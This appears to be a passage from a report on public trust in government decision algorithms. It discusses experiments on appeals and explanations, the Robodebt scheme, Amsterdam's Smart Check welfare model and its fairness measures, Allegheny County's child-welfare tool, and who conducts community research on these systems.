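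Distrust of one algorithm may also spread to others. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who lose trust in one government agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' AI. By contrast, King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which workers' experience with an employer's algorithm did not affect their views on government use of AI. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Having an algorithm as a boss affected the workers' satisfaction and performance, but it did not change their views on government AI, whether their experience was good or bad. The workers had only a couple of dollars at stake, however, and a family that loses its benefits might draw broader conclusions.

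### Appeals and explanations as remedies

Dong and colleagues told a random half of their British participants that claimants could appeal to public servants against the AI's decision, a safeguard that might reassure people who fear wrongful refusals. These participants believed more strongly that an appeal was possible, but were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide (p = 0.21). If appeals made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect in this experiment.

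According to the Max Planck Society's press release, information about appeals slightly increased trust in the AI. The test in the article measured people's preference between the AI and a public servant, and it didn't reliably show even a slight effect, so it is safer to say that the information had no clear effect.

A claimant may have good reasons to doubt the value of being able to appeal. An appeal takes time, and winning it months later won't pay this month's rent. A claimant who distrusts the agency may also expect its staff to uphold the algorithm's decision.

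Yet participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reacted badly to the warning that they might be unable to contest the AI's decisions. Perhaps people mind losing a right more than they value hearing about one they already expected to have. This can't be the whole explanation, because British participants in the welfare study who read nothing about appeals were noticeably less sure that they could appeal. The warning was also a full paragraph about the dangers of AI, while the welfare study presented the appeal as one detail among several, repeated across 20 versions.

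An agency shouldn't drop appeals just because offering them doesn't make people more comfortable with the system or more likely to trust it. Appeals can still correct wrongful refusals, which makes the system more trustworthy.

Explanations are another popular remedy for distrust. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,921 people in 20 countries read 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as recommending a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as choosing job candidates or supporting court decisions. Some scenarios included an explanation of the algorithm. People trusted the algorithms less when the stakes were high, but the explanations had no apparent effect overall.

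The experiment is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the ones it tested were so poor. In the restaurant scenario, participants read that the algorithm "relies on clustering learning methods" and had predicted accurately in the past. Few people could use the description of the method, and a rejected job applicant couldn't learn from it which facts counted against her or how to correct them. The hiring scenario also put participants in the position of the employer who uses the software, not the applicant. An employer mainly needs to know whether the software picks good candidates, so the results may not apply to the people it rejects.

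People's existing knowledge of statistics mattered more than the explanations. Those who scored higher on a test of statistical literacy trusted algorithms more in low-stakes scenarios but less in high-stakes ones. The researchers think that people who understand statistics realise that a model can be accurate on average and still fail badly in an individual case. If they are right, teaching people about algorithms could give them good reason to be less comfortable with a risk score. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, with an average age of 26, so older people and those who rarely go online may respond differently.

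General reassurance doesn't seem to work much better. In a 2023 online experiment in Belgium, described by Biały and colleagues, Kleizen and colleagues gave people information about ethical AI in government. It had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing privacy concerns and their existing trust in government or AI were better predictors. Unlike the British welfare study, this experiment considered existing trust, and the result fits the idea that trust in an institution carries over to its tools. But the researchers didn't assign existing trust at random, so this part of the result is a correlation.

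### When the decision is unwelcome

People may support an algorithm in principle but object once it makes a decision they dislike. Trust in the decision-maker might make them more willing to accept that decision. In *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations*, Lünich and Kieslich (2021) tested this in Germany in March and April 2021, when vaccines were still scarce.

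The question had come up in practice earlier that year, when the state of Bavaria used an algorithm that gave vaccination appointments to older people first. It assigned younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, a random age between 80 and 100, so people who were actually 80 ended up behind almost all of them.

Lünich and Kieslich told 1,602 people that either a computer system or Germany's standing commission on vaccination had drawn up a plan to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first. Participants liked early vaccination for teachers much more than for prisoners, with average ratings of 4.31 and 2.09 out of 5. As expected, they rated the plan's legitimacy 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale when it favoured prisoners.

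People who trusted the decision-maker marked the plan down for favouring prisoners about as much as people who didn't, whether the decision-maker was the computer or the commission. However, people who trusted AI in general were much more likely to think that computers could help distribute vaccines.

One weakness is that the legitimacy questions covered whether participants agreed with the decision and were satisfied with it. A person can think that a commission had the right to make a decision and still disagree with it. A narrower measure of legitimacy might have shown a benefit from trust. The scenario also differs from a claim for benefits, because most participants were judging a plan for other people, not a refusal of their own application.

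Chugunova and Luhan similarly found that most participants preferred an algorithm to a person for redistributing money, but rated people's decisions more favourably. The ratings depended mainly on participants' own financial interests and ideas of fairness. Participants tolerated decisions that departed from their ideals for a reason they could understand, but reacted very negatively to those that fitted no principle of fairness. An agency that asks for people's approval before it introduces an algorithm may therefore find much more support than it would after the algorithm's first refusals.

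### When people expect the official to be biased

In the COVID-19 experiment by Bigman and colleagues, reading about racial bias among doctors made an algorithm more appealing. Other experiments have found the same effect with employers, lenders, universities and the police, although its size depends heavily on how researchers describe the choice.

Impartiality is less attractive to people who expect to benefit from a personal impression. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, first asked 118 people to imagine that they had applied for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where an AI would. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but about 77 percent chose the manager. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that the machine "doesn't take into account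 my charm".

The researchers then told another 369 people that the human decision-maker had preferences about characteristics such as race, gender, age or social class. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the bias favoured the participant, 63 percent chose the human over the AI. When it went against them, only 19 percent did. When they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 63 percent chose the AI.

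The description of the AI made this large reversal easy. Participants read that it would ignore demographic factors and judge only their qualifications, so they were choosing between a certainly biased person and a certainly unbiased machine. Real applicants have no guarantee that an AI will judge them this way.

In a third, more realistic experiment, 318 people imagined applying for a job as a retail manager. Half imagined that they came from a prestigious store and were respected in their profession. The others imagined that they came from an insignificant store and that people in the industry looked down on them. Only 19 percent of the respected applicants wanted an AI to interview them, compared with 41 percent of those who expected disrespect. Most people in both groups still preferred a human manager.

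Claudy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask what participants thought of the people who design or adjust the AI. Their results therefore can't show whether people who blame a whole institution, not just one prejudiced official, would still prefer its AI.

People's choice between officials and automation can also depend on which officials they have in mind. Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a summary in French, describes an experiment by Miller and Keiser with 116 Black and 278 white Americans in December 2019. Participants read a fictional news story about a local government choosing between police officers and a red-light camera for a dangerous junction. Only the photograph varied, showing either two Black officers or two white ones. Among Black participants, 43 percent preferred the camera when the officers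 were Black and 59 percent when they were white. The photograph made no significant difference to white participants' preferences.

Among Black participants who saw white officers, 36 percent ranked the likelihood of a search as one of the two most important factors in judging whether the police were fair, compared with 16 percent of those who saw Black officers. A camera can issue a fine but can't search a car, so participants may have preferred cameras because they wanted to avoid an encounter with the police. The sample was small, with about 58 Black participants in each group, so the difference in preference for cameras comes down to roughly nine people.

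*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, also used a conjoint experiment that varied who the official was. People preferred officials from minority groups to AI, and minority citizens did so especially strongly. They had no clear preference between AI and an official from outside their own group. A general question about "humans or algorithms" would not capture this, because people may picture very different humans.

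Political loyalties can have a similar effect. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, found that partisans were more accepting of AI in policy-making, and thought it more impartial, when the policy leaned towards the other side. People sometimes seem to value a neutral machine mainly as a check on their opponents, so their support may not last if their own side takes over.

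These experiments show that doubts about a human decision-maker can create support for an algorithm, but they do not show whether doubts about an institution reduce that support. In Miller and Keiser's story, the same local government would run the camera regardless of which officers appeared in the photograph. An experiment could test the effect of doubts about the institution by showing everyone the same officers and varying who runs the camera, for example the police department or an independent road safety agency.

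## What happened where systems were deployed

Most people in the experiments were judging algorithms that would never decide anything about them. Records of real systems can show whether people were right to distrust an algorithm and what they did about it. In Australia, claimants had very good reason for distrust. The records from Amsterdam and Allegheny County are harder to interpret. In St. Paul, Minnesota, opponents stopped a system before it had a record.

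### An averaging rule that created debts

From 2016, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determined that fortnight's benefit. Tax office records usually showed only what an employer had paid over the whole year. Software compared the two sets of figures and, if a claimant didn't explain a discrepancy, divided the annual figure into 26 equal parts and treated each as one fortnight's earnings.

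Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then stops claiming and works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She reports everything correctly. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, so the software assumes that she earned:

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight

If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplification of the real rules), earnings of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450. The software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$5,850 (13 fortnights × A$450), when she owes nothing. Averaging is only reliable for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits often don't.

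People learned of their debts from a letter or an online notice, and some from a debt collector. To disprove a debt, they had to find payslips that could be years old. Some appealed to a tribunal and won, but the government kept averaging without challenging those rulings in court. Claimants published their stories on a website called Not My Debt, and legal aid lawyers went to the Federal Court. The government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund, and in November 2019 it conceded in her case that averaging had not established a valid debt. A class action followed. The judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

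A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

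Distrust of Robodebt was clearly warranted, mainly because officials went ahead with the scheme despite advice from the agency's own lawyers. The software was the smallest part of the problem. Its arithmetic was easy to follow, and a more sophisticated model wouldn't have made officials heed the legal advice.

It is harder to say how much Robodebt reduced trust in government. The commission collected testimony, including from people the scheme had made feel like criminals, but measuring the change would require comparing trust before and after. The case may also help explain why British claimants in the welfare experiments were not clearly more willing to accept an AI when they could appeal to a person. An Australian who won an appeal cleared one debt, but the agency kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

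### A welfare check that claimants' representatives rejected

Amsterdam set out to avoid this kind of failure when it began designing a tool called Smart Check in 2019. City officials knew that an algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

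In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, an algorithm, was meant to take over the first reading. It used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

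The city sought advice from its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents, including benefit recipients, and representatives of interest groups. The city describes on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, a detailed presentation in late 2021 on the algorithm's purpose, data and possible biases, followed by questions and discussion. The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

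Council members objected that treating a person's age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. They also objected to the city processing everybody's data without democratic control, and thought this disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The last argument is weaker than it seems, because Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud.

The council had asked the city to abandon the experiment, but officials treated its advice as a list of problems to fix. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the experiment. Its website says that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing the algorithm, which may be true of the choice of variables.

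Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He may be right. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists, "We distrusted it from the start." Although this distrust came before the evidence, the city's own tests soon gave it some support.

### Four ways to count unfair suspicion

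Amsterdam trained the first version of its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. When the city's analysts tested it in May 2022, they found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
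|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the fourth, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

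The measures conflict because the rate of suspicious applications in the data differs between the two groups. The table implies that about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of Dutch applicants. If those labels are right, a perfect model would still flag non-Dutch people more often. But the labels came from city staff, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An applicant who thinks investigators treat migrants unfairly has no reason to accept the 60 percent figure, and no test that uses the same labels can show whether that figure is right.

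To correct the bias, analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from everyone else. They did the reverse among applications with nothing to investigate. The model then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did an existing bias against full-time parents.

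Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. An agency can only correct the biases it thinks to measure, and the city later confirmed that it had not checked whether applicants had children.

### The pilot and its end

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, people whom the model flagged could be investigated. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

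Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. One likely cause was that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the training data had a much higher share of suspicious cases than the population the model was meant to score. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

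The bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of what the first test found.

The city gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is doubtful. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first reading during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

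But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3 percent of the women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 13. So the results were not strong evidence of discrimination, but they didn't show that the model was fair either.

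In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The Participation Council distrusted the system because it feared discrimination, which was at least reasonable. But ending the pilot returned the first reading to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others in the city's tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Van der Vliet told the journalists that the council had always said caseworkers discriminated. She and other advocates cared more about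 benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and the city's distrust of them. The evidence from Amsterdam therefore supports her distrust of the whole screening process more than the view that the algorithm was worse than the staff.

The city abolished the council in January 2024, not long after Smart Check ended, citing an evaluation that found the council system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published decision does not connect the abolition with Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor that can give advice but can't block a project. The city executive appoints its members and excludes anyone whose term on the old council has ended, to give other people a turn. That is a normal reason for term limits, but it also means that the people who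 advised against Smart Check can't use that experience on the new council.

Residents who look up Smart Check may also get the wrong idea of how it performed. Its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists the tool as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. A register is supposed to help people decide whether to trust an algorithm, and it can't do that if officials don't add the pilot's results.

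Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report from December, describes an algorithm that the agency responsible for childcare benefits has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of money, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025, the national audit office found serious flaws. Staff who look for misuse of benefits could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents, and the auditors worried that the agency could use what parents disclosed for fraud enforcement. The agency still uses the algorithm and hasn't put it on the public register. American parents in the workshops had feared that help connected to an agency would bring more surveillance, and that fear would be plausible here.

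### The dispute over Allegheny's tool

Allegheny County has kept using its family screening tool despite years of criticism. An audit for the ACLU found a racial gap in the tool's "high risk" labels. The audit used records from before the county introduced the tool, so it shows how the model would have scored families but not what call screeners did with the scores.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied the screeners' decisions and estimated in 2022 that if the algorithm had decided alone, the county's investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With people making the final decisions, the gap was 9 points. County officials told the Associated Press that this research was "hypothetical", since workers can always override the tool.

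That answers only part of the criticism. If workers had to correct the scores to keep the gap down, families depend on workers continuing to do so, and a later director could tell staff to follow the scores more closely. But critics can't treat the 20-point gap as harm that actually happened to families.

The economist Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. They found that racial gaps in what happened to families after a report had narrowed. This comparison is closer to what matters to families, but the developers have an obvious interest in the result, and other changes in the county over the same period could have contributed to it.

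The two results are compatible because the decisions people make with a score can be more equal than both the score itself and the decisions they made before it existed. Evidence that would settle the dispute for a statistician might not persuade a parent, however. Even if the county removes Black and white children at more similar rates, a mother who thinks it removes far too many children of both races has little reason to trust it more.

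Families don't see their scores and may not know the tool exists, so most of the challenges to it came from lawyers, journalists and academics. In 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining complaints that the tool might discriminate against people with disabilities.

### A score that St. Paul never calculated

In St. Paul, opponents acted before there was a system to audit. In 2018, the city, the surrounding Ramsey County and the public school district signed an agreement to combine their records on children. They planned to use the data to predict which children were at risk of getting into trouble with the law and offer them help early.

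Parents, teachers and community groups formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm. They feared that a school would treat a child as a criminal if it expected the child to become one, and that the records would carry over existing racial differences in how schools and police punished children. The three public bodies dissolved the agreement in early 2019.

We can't tell whether the coalition was right about what the scores would have done, because nobody ever calculated one. The model might have directed support to children who needed it, or police might eventually have gained access to the scores. But opponents had a reasonable case without predicting the model's accuracy, because the agreement allowed institutions with very different powers to share data. A parent who trusted a teacher with information about a difficult year at home now had to trust the county with it too.

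Comparing St. Paul with Allegheny County helps show how distrust turns into opposition. People in St. Paul found out about the plan while officials could still easily abandon it, and organisations were ready to act on their behalf. A family in Allegheny County usually has to face an investigation alone before finding out that a score contributed to it, and may never find out.

### What usually leads to withdrawal

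*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) looked for patterns in 40 campaigns against algorithms, including chatbots, hiring software, facial recognition and welfare systems. By the time of the study, owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms in at least one place.

The researchers built a timeline of each campaign and identified six phases. Critics discover that an algorithm exists or does harm, gather evidence, and publicise it. They then argue with the owner, who decides whether to repair or abandon the system. The last phase covers what happens after abandonment. Campaigns often skip phases or return to earlier ones.

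Publicity seems to matter a lot. Oregon's human services department ended a four-year pilot of a child welfare tool two weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation of the one used in Allegheny County. During those two weeks, a US senator contacted the department about racial bias. The article helped to end the tool in Oregon, although Allegheny County kept its own.

Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice, and large independent audits often persuaded them. Courts could force others to stop, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care was affected by an algorithm spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement. Owners also found it harder to drop an algorithm that other work depended on. When courts ruled against systems for assessing benefits, officials had to scramble to find another way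 to allocate care.

Companies tended to abandon consumer products faster than governments abandoned systems that judge people. A chatbot's users can see what it does, post screenshots and stop using it, while benefit claimants may not know that an algorithm is involved.

Abandoning an algorithm rarely repaired the harm it had already done. In most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm after using it, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the owner had reconsidered past decisions. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose home care its algorithm had severely cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position got no compensation. The British exam grades were an exception, because exam boards replaced all of them. People whose cases were never reopened would have good reason to keep distrusting an agency after it dropped the software.

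None of this shows how often algorithms fail, or how often people are right to distrust them. Johnson and colleagues included only systems that critics wanted to stop or that owners had already abandoned, and chose among them partly by how much public information existed. The fact that 24 of the 40 were abandoned therefore doesn't mean that most criticised algorithms are, let alone that most algorithms should be. The researchers also relied on public explanations, and an organisation that cites fairness concerns may have had financial reasons too.

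Such a collection mostly leaves out systems that work without attracting attention. Later reports of maltreatment fell in a randomised trial of the risk score in Northampton County, but that result gives journalists much less to write about than a wrongful debt does. If people hear mainly about the failures, they may come to distrust systems that would have helped them.

But studies of public campaigns also miss some harmful systems. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public learned of it from a report. Without that report, there would have been no campaign for researchers to study, even if the software had harmed the people police were sent to watch.

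## Whether people feel represented by researchers and builders

In St. Paul and Amsterdam, people opposed algorithms partly because they distrusted the institutions that would use them. People may also distrust the researchers and builders behind an algorithm. A mother might doubt that a statistician at a distant university knows anything about her life, or suspect him of working for the agency that investigated her. In either case she doesn't feel represented by him, which could affect her comfort with the algorithm separately from her trust in the agency.

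To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people how much they trust institutions such as courts and welfare agencies, how comfortable they are with algorithms, and whether they feel that researchers represent people like them. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Stapleton and colleagues asked their participants about the child welfare system and predictive tools, but not about researchers. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people after an experiment on group decisions. The interviews covered trust, comfort with an AI interviewer and whether people felt represented in the process, which is different from feeling represented by the people who designed it.

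The gap is unsurprising given what researchers usually study. Biały and colleagues describe a review of 58 studies on how fair people find automated decisions. Those studies mostly examined features of the algorithm, respondents' demographics, the consequences of the decisions and comparisons with human decision-makers. The evidence for any link between feeling represented and comfort with algorithms therefore comes from separate lines of research, most of which measure something slightly different.

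### Who people think writes the algorithms

Many participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops held programmers responsible for unfair results, though they didn't necessarily think programmers meant harm. They pictured programmers as mostly privileged white men who didn't understand the lives of other users. When a facilitator asked one group who writes algorithms, one participant said people assume it is white males and another said "Ivy League people". A third laughed, said "I was going to say rich white men", and later wondered whether this made them racist. The details about wealth and elite universities come from this one exchange, so we can't tell how many of the 44 participants would have agreed with them.

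Participants thought programmers' backgrounds mattered because people can't allow for things they have never encountered. One said programmers may leave things out of an equation "because they don't know that reality", and wanted companies to hire more diverse staff. The welfare experiments give this argument some support, since people who weren't claimants misjudged what claimants wanted.

But hiring different programmers would fix only some of the problems. Other participants blamed the public for unfair search suggestions, because the suggestions reflect what people type, and some blamed the news media. Participants rarely mentioned unrepresentative training data or unequal error rates, which technical experts often give as explanations. A diverse team could still train a risk score on an agency's skewed records. But a programmer who had been followed around by shop staff might have thought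 to check what a search engine suggests about Black teenagers before the company released it.

Some complaints were about motives, which better knowledge wouldn't change. One participant said people at technology companies could "make the change tonight if they wanted to", but would make sure it still benefited them. By contrast, a parent in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops thought predictive models might lead to fairer decisions "if they understood parents more".

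In New Zealand, the complaints were also about values and power. A participant in the session for blind and vision-impaired people, quoted by the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, suspected that the health professionals behind a waiting-list algorithm had left out disabled people's views, and said those professionals often have a different idea of "quality of life". If so, the algorithm could work as its builders intended and still rank disabled patients in a way those patients would reject.

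In the health story, the local health board planned to set up Māori and Pacific advisory groups. One of the Whānau Ora navigators dismissed this as a "token gesture" because they thought Māori should lead such groups themselves. Brown and Pendergrast quote another participant who wanted a Māori person at every level of the ministries, with equal decision-making power, funding and a team of researchers working from a Māori perspective.

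### Does it help if the scientist is like you?

The political scientist James Druckman and his co-authors studied groups that trust scientists less than other people do and are underrepresented among scientists. They found that members of these groups trusted scientists more when the scientists resembled them. They also thought such scientists were more benevolent and, in most cases, had more integrity. Women, for instance, trusted female scientists more than male scientists. People from more trusting groups were mostly indifferent to who the scientist was.

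This suggests that a more diverse research team could gain the trust of wary people without losing much trust among others. The researchers included rural and poorer people in their idea of diversity, as well as women and ethnic minorities, so a team could be racially diverse and still seem remote to a family on welfare.

But these results concern scientists in general, and a family may judge the developer of a risk score mainly by who pays for it. A Black mother might see a Black developer who works for a child protection agency as benevolent, or as being on the agency's side. There is also a risk that families would trust a model more if the agency sent a more relatable person to present it, even though the model would be no more trustworthy.

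### Who ran the workshops

The teams behind the main American workshops had very different relationships with the institutions they studied.

| | Brown and colleagues | Woodruff and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to builders and users | Worked with a child welfare agency to help develop a model | Three of the four researchers had Google affiliations, and the workshops took place at Google | University researchers working independently of any agency |
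| What they asked people to consider | How an agency should design and use a model | What a technology company should do about unfair results | Whether agencies should use models at all, and what they could do instead |
| The researchers | Included a designer, a statistician and two developers of Allegheny County's tool | All white and college-educated | Mostly white or Asian academics with little personal experience of child welfare, plus a Black and Latina co-author who works in it |

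The sponsor could affect what people are willing to say. A parent with an open case might hold back in front of researchers who work with an agency, even if they promise confidentiality. Or she might speak up because they can pass her complaints on to someone who can act on them. In the Google workshops, where participants knew the company was involved, some blamed the people searching rather than the search engine. They may have believed this or said it to be polite, though others in the same workshops were angry with the company.

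A sponsor's aims can also affect how researchers interpret the answers. CSDA describes Brown and colleagues' project as a pilot to test whether the community could inform guidelines for "trusted use of algorithms". In the 2020 talk about the study, Chouldechova warned that even a reliable tool may face "significant obstacles in getting the public to trust it". According to Stapleton and colleagues, the earlier team asked what researchers working with agencies could do to "raise comfort levels among affected communities", and part of the answer was to encourage positive relationships between workers and families. That advice is sensible if the tool is good and the agency is fair, but a mother who thinks the agency wrongly took her child may not feel that researchers who want her to be more comfortable speak for her.

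The question each team asked had a more obvious effect, both in Brown and colleagues' discussions of design and in Woodruff and colleagues' study, which asked people to imagine being in charge at a technology company. Participants said they found this empowering, but it also led them to focus on what a company could do, such as changing its search suggestions, rather than what a regulator or a court could do.

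Stapleton and colleagues left more open and were independent of any agency, but they weren't neutral. Their recruitment notice said the study aimed to identify people's "concerns" with predictive technologies, which gave people who liked the technology less reason to reply. They also concluded that child welfare agencies should not use these models at all. Part of their funding came from a National Science Foundation programme run in collaboration with Amazon, so it wasn't entirely separate from the technology industry.

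The effect of the researchers' own backgrounds on the results is harder to judge. The participant who wondered whether "rich white men" was a racist answer was speaking to a white research team, and others may have kept similar thoughts to themselves. In Stapleton and colleagues' study, a white man ran all the workshops, and the team acknowledges that this may have influenced participants, many of whom were Black or Latina women. They could have softened their criticism for him, or exaggerated it if they thought he wanted to hear it. Backgrounds also matter after the workshops, and Woodruff and colleagues say they may have missed context or nuance that a more diverse team would have noticed.

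We can't tell from these studies whether the sponsor, the question or the researchers mattered most, because all three changed together. Chouldechova worked on both child welfare studies, so a contrast between sympathetic and hostile researchers probably doesn't fully explain the stronger opposition in the second. A better test would keep the facilitators and questions the same, and randomly assign groups to be told that either an agency or a parents' organisation had commissioned the work.

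### Suspicion of independent researchers

Stapleton and colleagues told participants that no agency was involved in running or funding their study, but some remained suspicious. One, a psychologist and lawyer, speculated that the "inventors" of the models were behind it and wanted to learn how to resist objections from sceptics. A parent who works as an advocate asked the lead researcher to consider whether he was doing the study to publish a paper and advance his career or to help families.

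The psychologist was a white man, like the lead researcher, but this didn't reassure him. He worried about whose interests the study served. Stapleton and colleagues wrote that such suspicions "seem justified", because most earlier computing research on child welfare had either helped to develop algorithms for assessing families or involved working with agencies.

The parent's question is harder to answer, because research can help both families and the researcher's career. Stapleton and colleagues kept participants anonymous, partly to protect workers from retaliation by their employers. They acknowledge that this meant taking academic credit for the ideas of people whose lives were very different from their own.

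Participants also described research that would support them, and their proposals were more about who gets to use the results than who the researchers are. Some suggested studying families who had successfully fought an agency, so that others could learn from their strategies. Others wanted data that would help parent advocates check an agency's claims about a parent.

However, researchers who take the families' side may find it harder to change what agencies do. Stapleton and colleagues admit that agencies "have no reason to listen" to their suggestions, whereas a team that works with an agency may influence the model, within limits the agency sets. Families may therefore have to choose between researchers who seem to represent them and those who can influence agencies. Stapleton and colleagues' answer is to work with community and workers' groups that can put pressure on agencies from outside.

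### Relationships before questions

The New Zealand team expected the people it wanted to hear from to be wary. Researchers, government and nonprofits had approached them many times before, "with little reciprocity or progress to show for it", according to the essay in New Public. The team therefore tried to form relationships with the communities before asking them about algorithms.

The team began with organisations and advocates who already worked with these communities, and they helped to recruit participants. The team aimed to communicate openly and consistently, and to make people feel that it would listen to them and respect what they said. Most workshops were for a single group. Each began with a welcome, introductions and shared food before people split into small groups to discuss the stories.

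Participants could also describe their own ethnicity and any disability. The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand says this let it record the different Pacific nations people came from, which would have been lost under a single "Pacific" category. For a separate part of the project, *Maori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision Making* (2020), West and colleagues reviewed existing research and held a wānanga (a meeting for discussion and learning) with Māori experts.

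This approach probably made people more candid. One participant in a project that reported to a government minister said that people lie to the government's agents. But the team had no comparison group recruited in the ordinary way, and it published no measure of whether participants felt represented. Recruiting through organisations may also miss people who distrust those organisations as well.

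The relationships were formed before the workshops, but after the council had decided to study trust, which Māori experts then said was a poor way to frame the issue. Participants could speak freely about algorithms, but they had no say in the project's topic. An earlier conversation might have led to a different project, perhaps one about obligations and power.

### Why people tire of consultation

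People who have often given their time without seeing any result have good reason to be wary of the next request. A workshop takes an evening and may involve a painful conversation, while the benefit depends on officials they may never meet. Even sincere researchers may be unable to deliver it. For example, Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after the city's Participation Council advised stopping it.

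The New Zealand project may have made it harder for the next research team to persuade these communities to take part. The council told the minister it was "not our style to drop a report on your desk and walk away", but the council closed in late 2022. Two years later, Brown and Pendergrast reported that its recommendations were "not directly implemented as suggested", although some initiatives had addressed similar themes. They listed engagement fatigue and the question of "who does the research" among the limitations of their approach.

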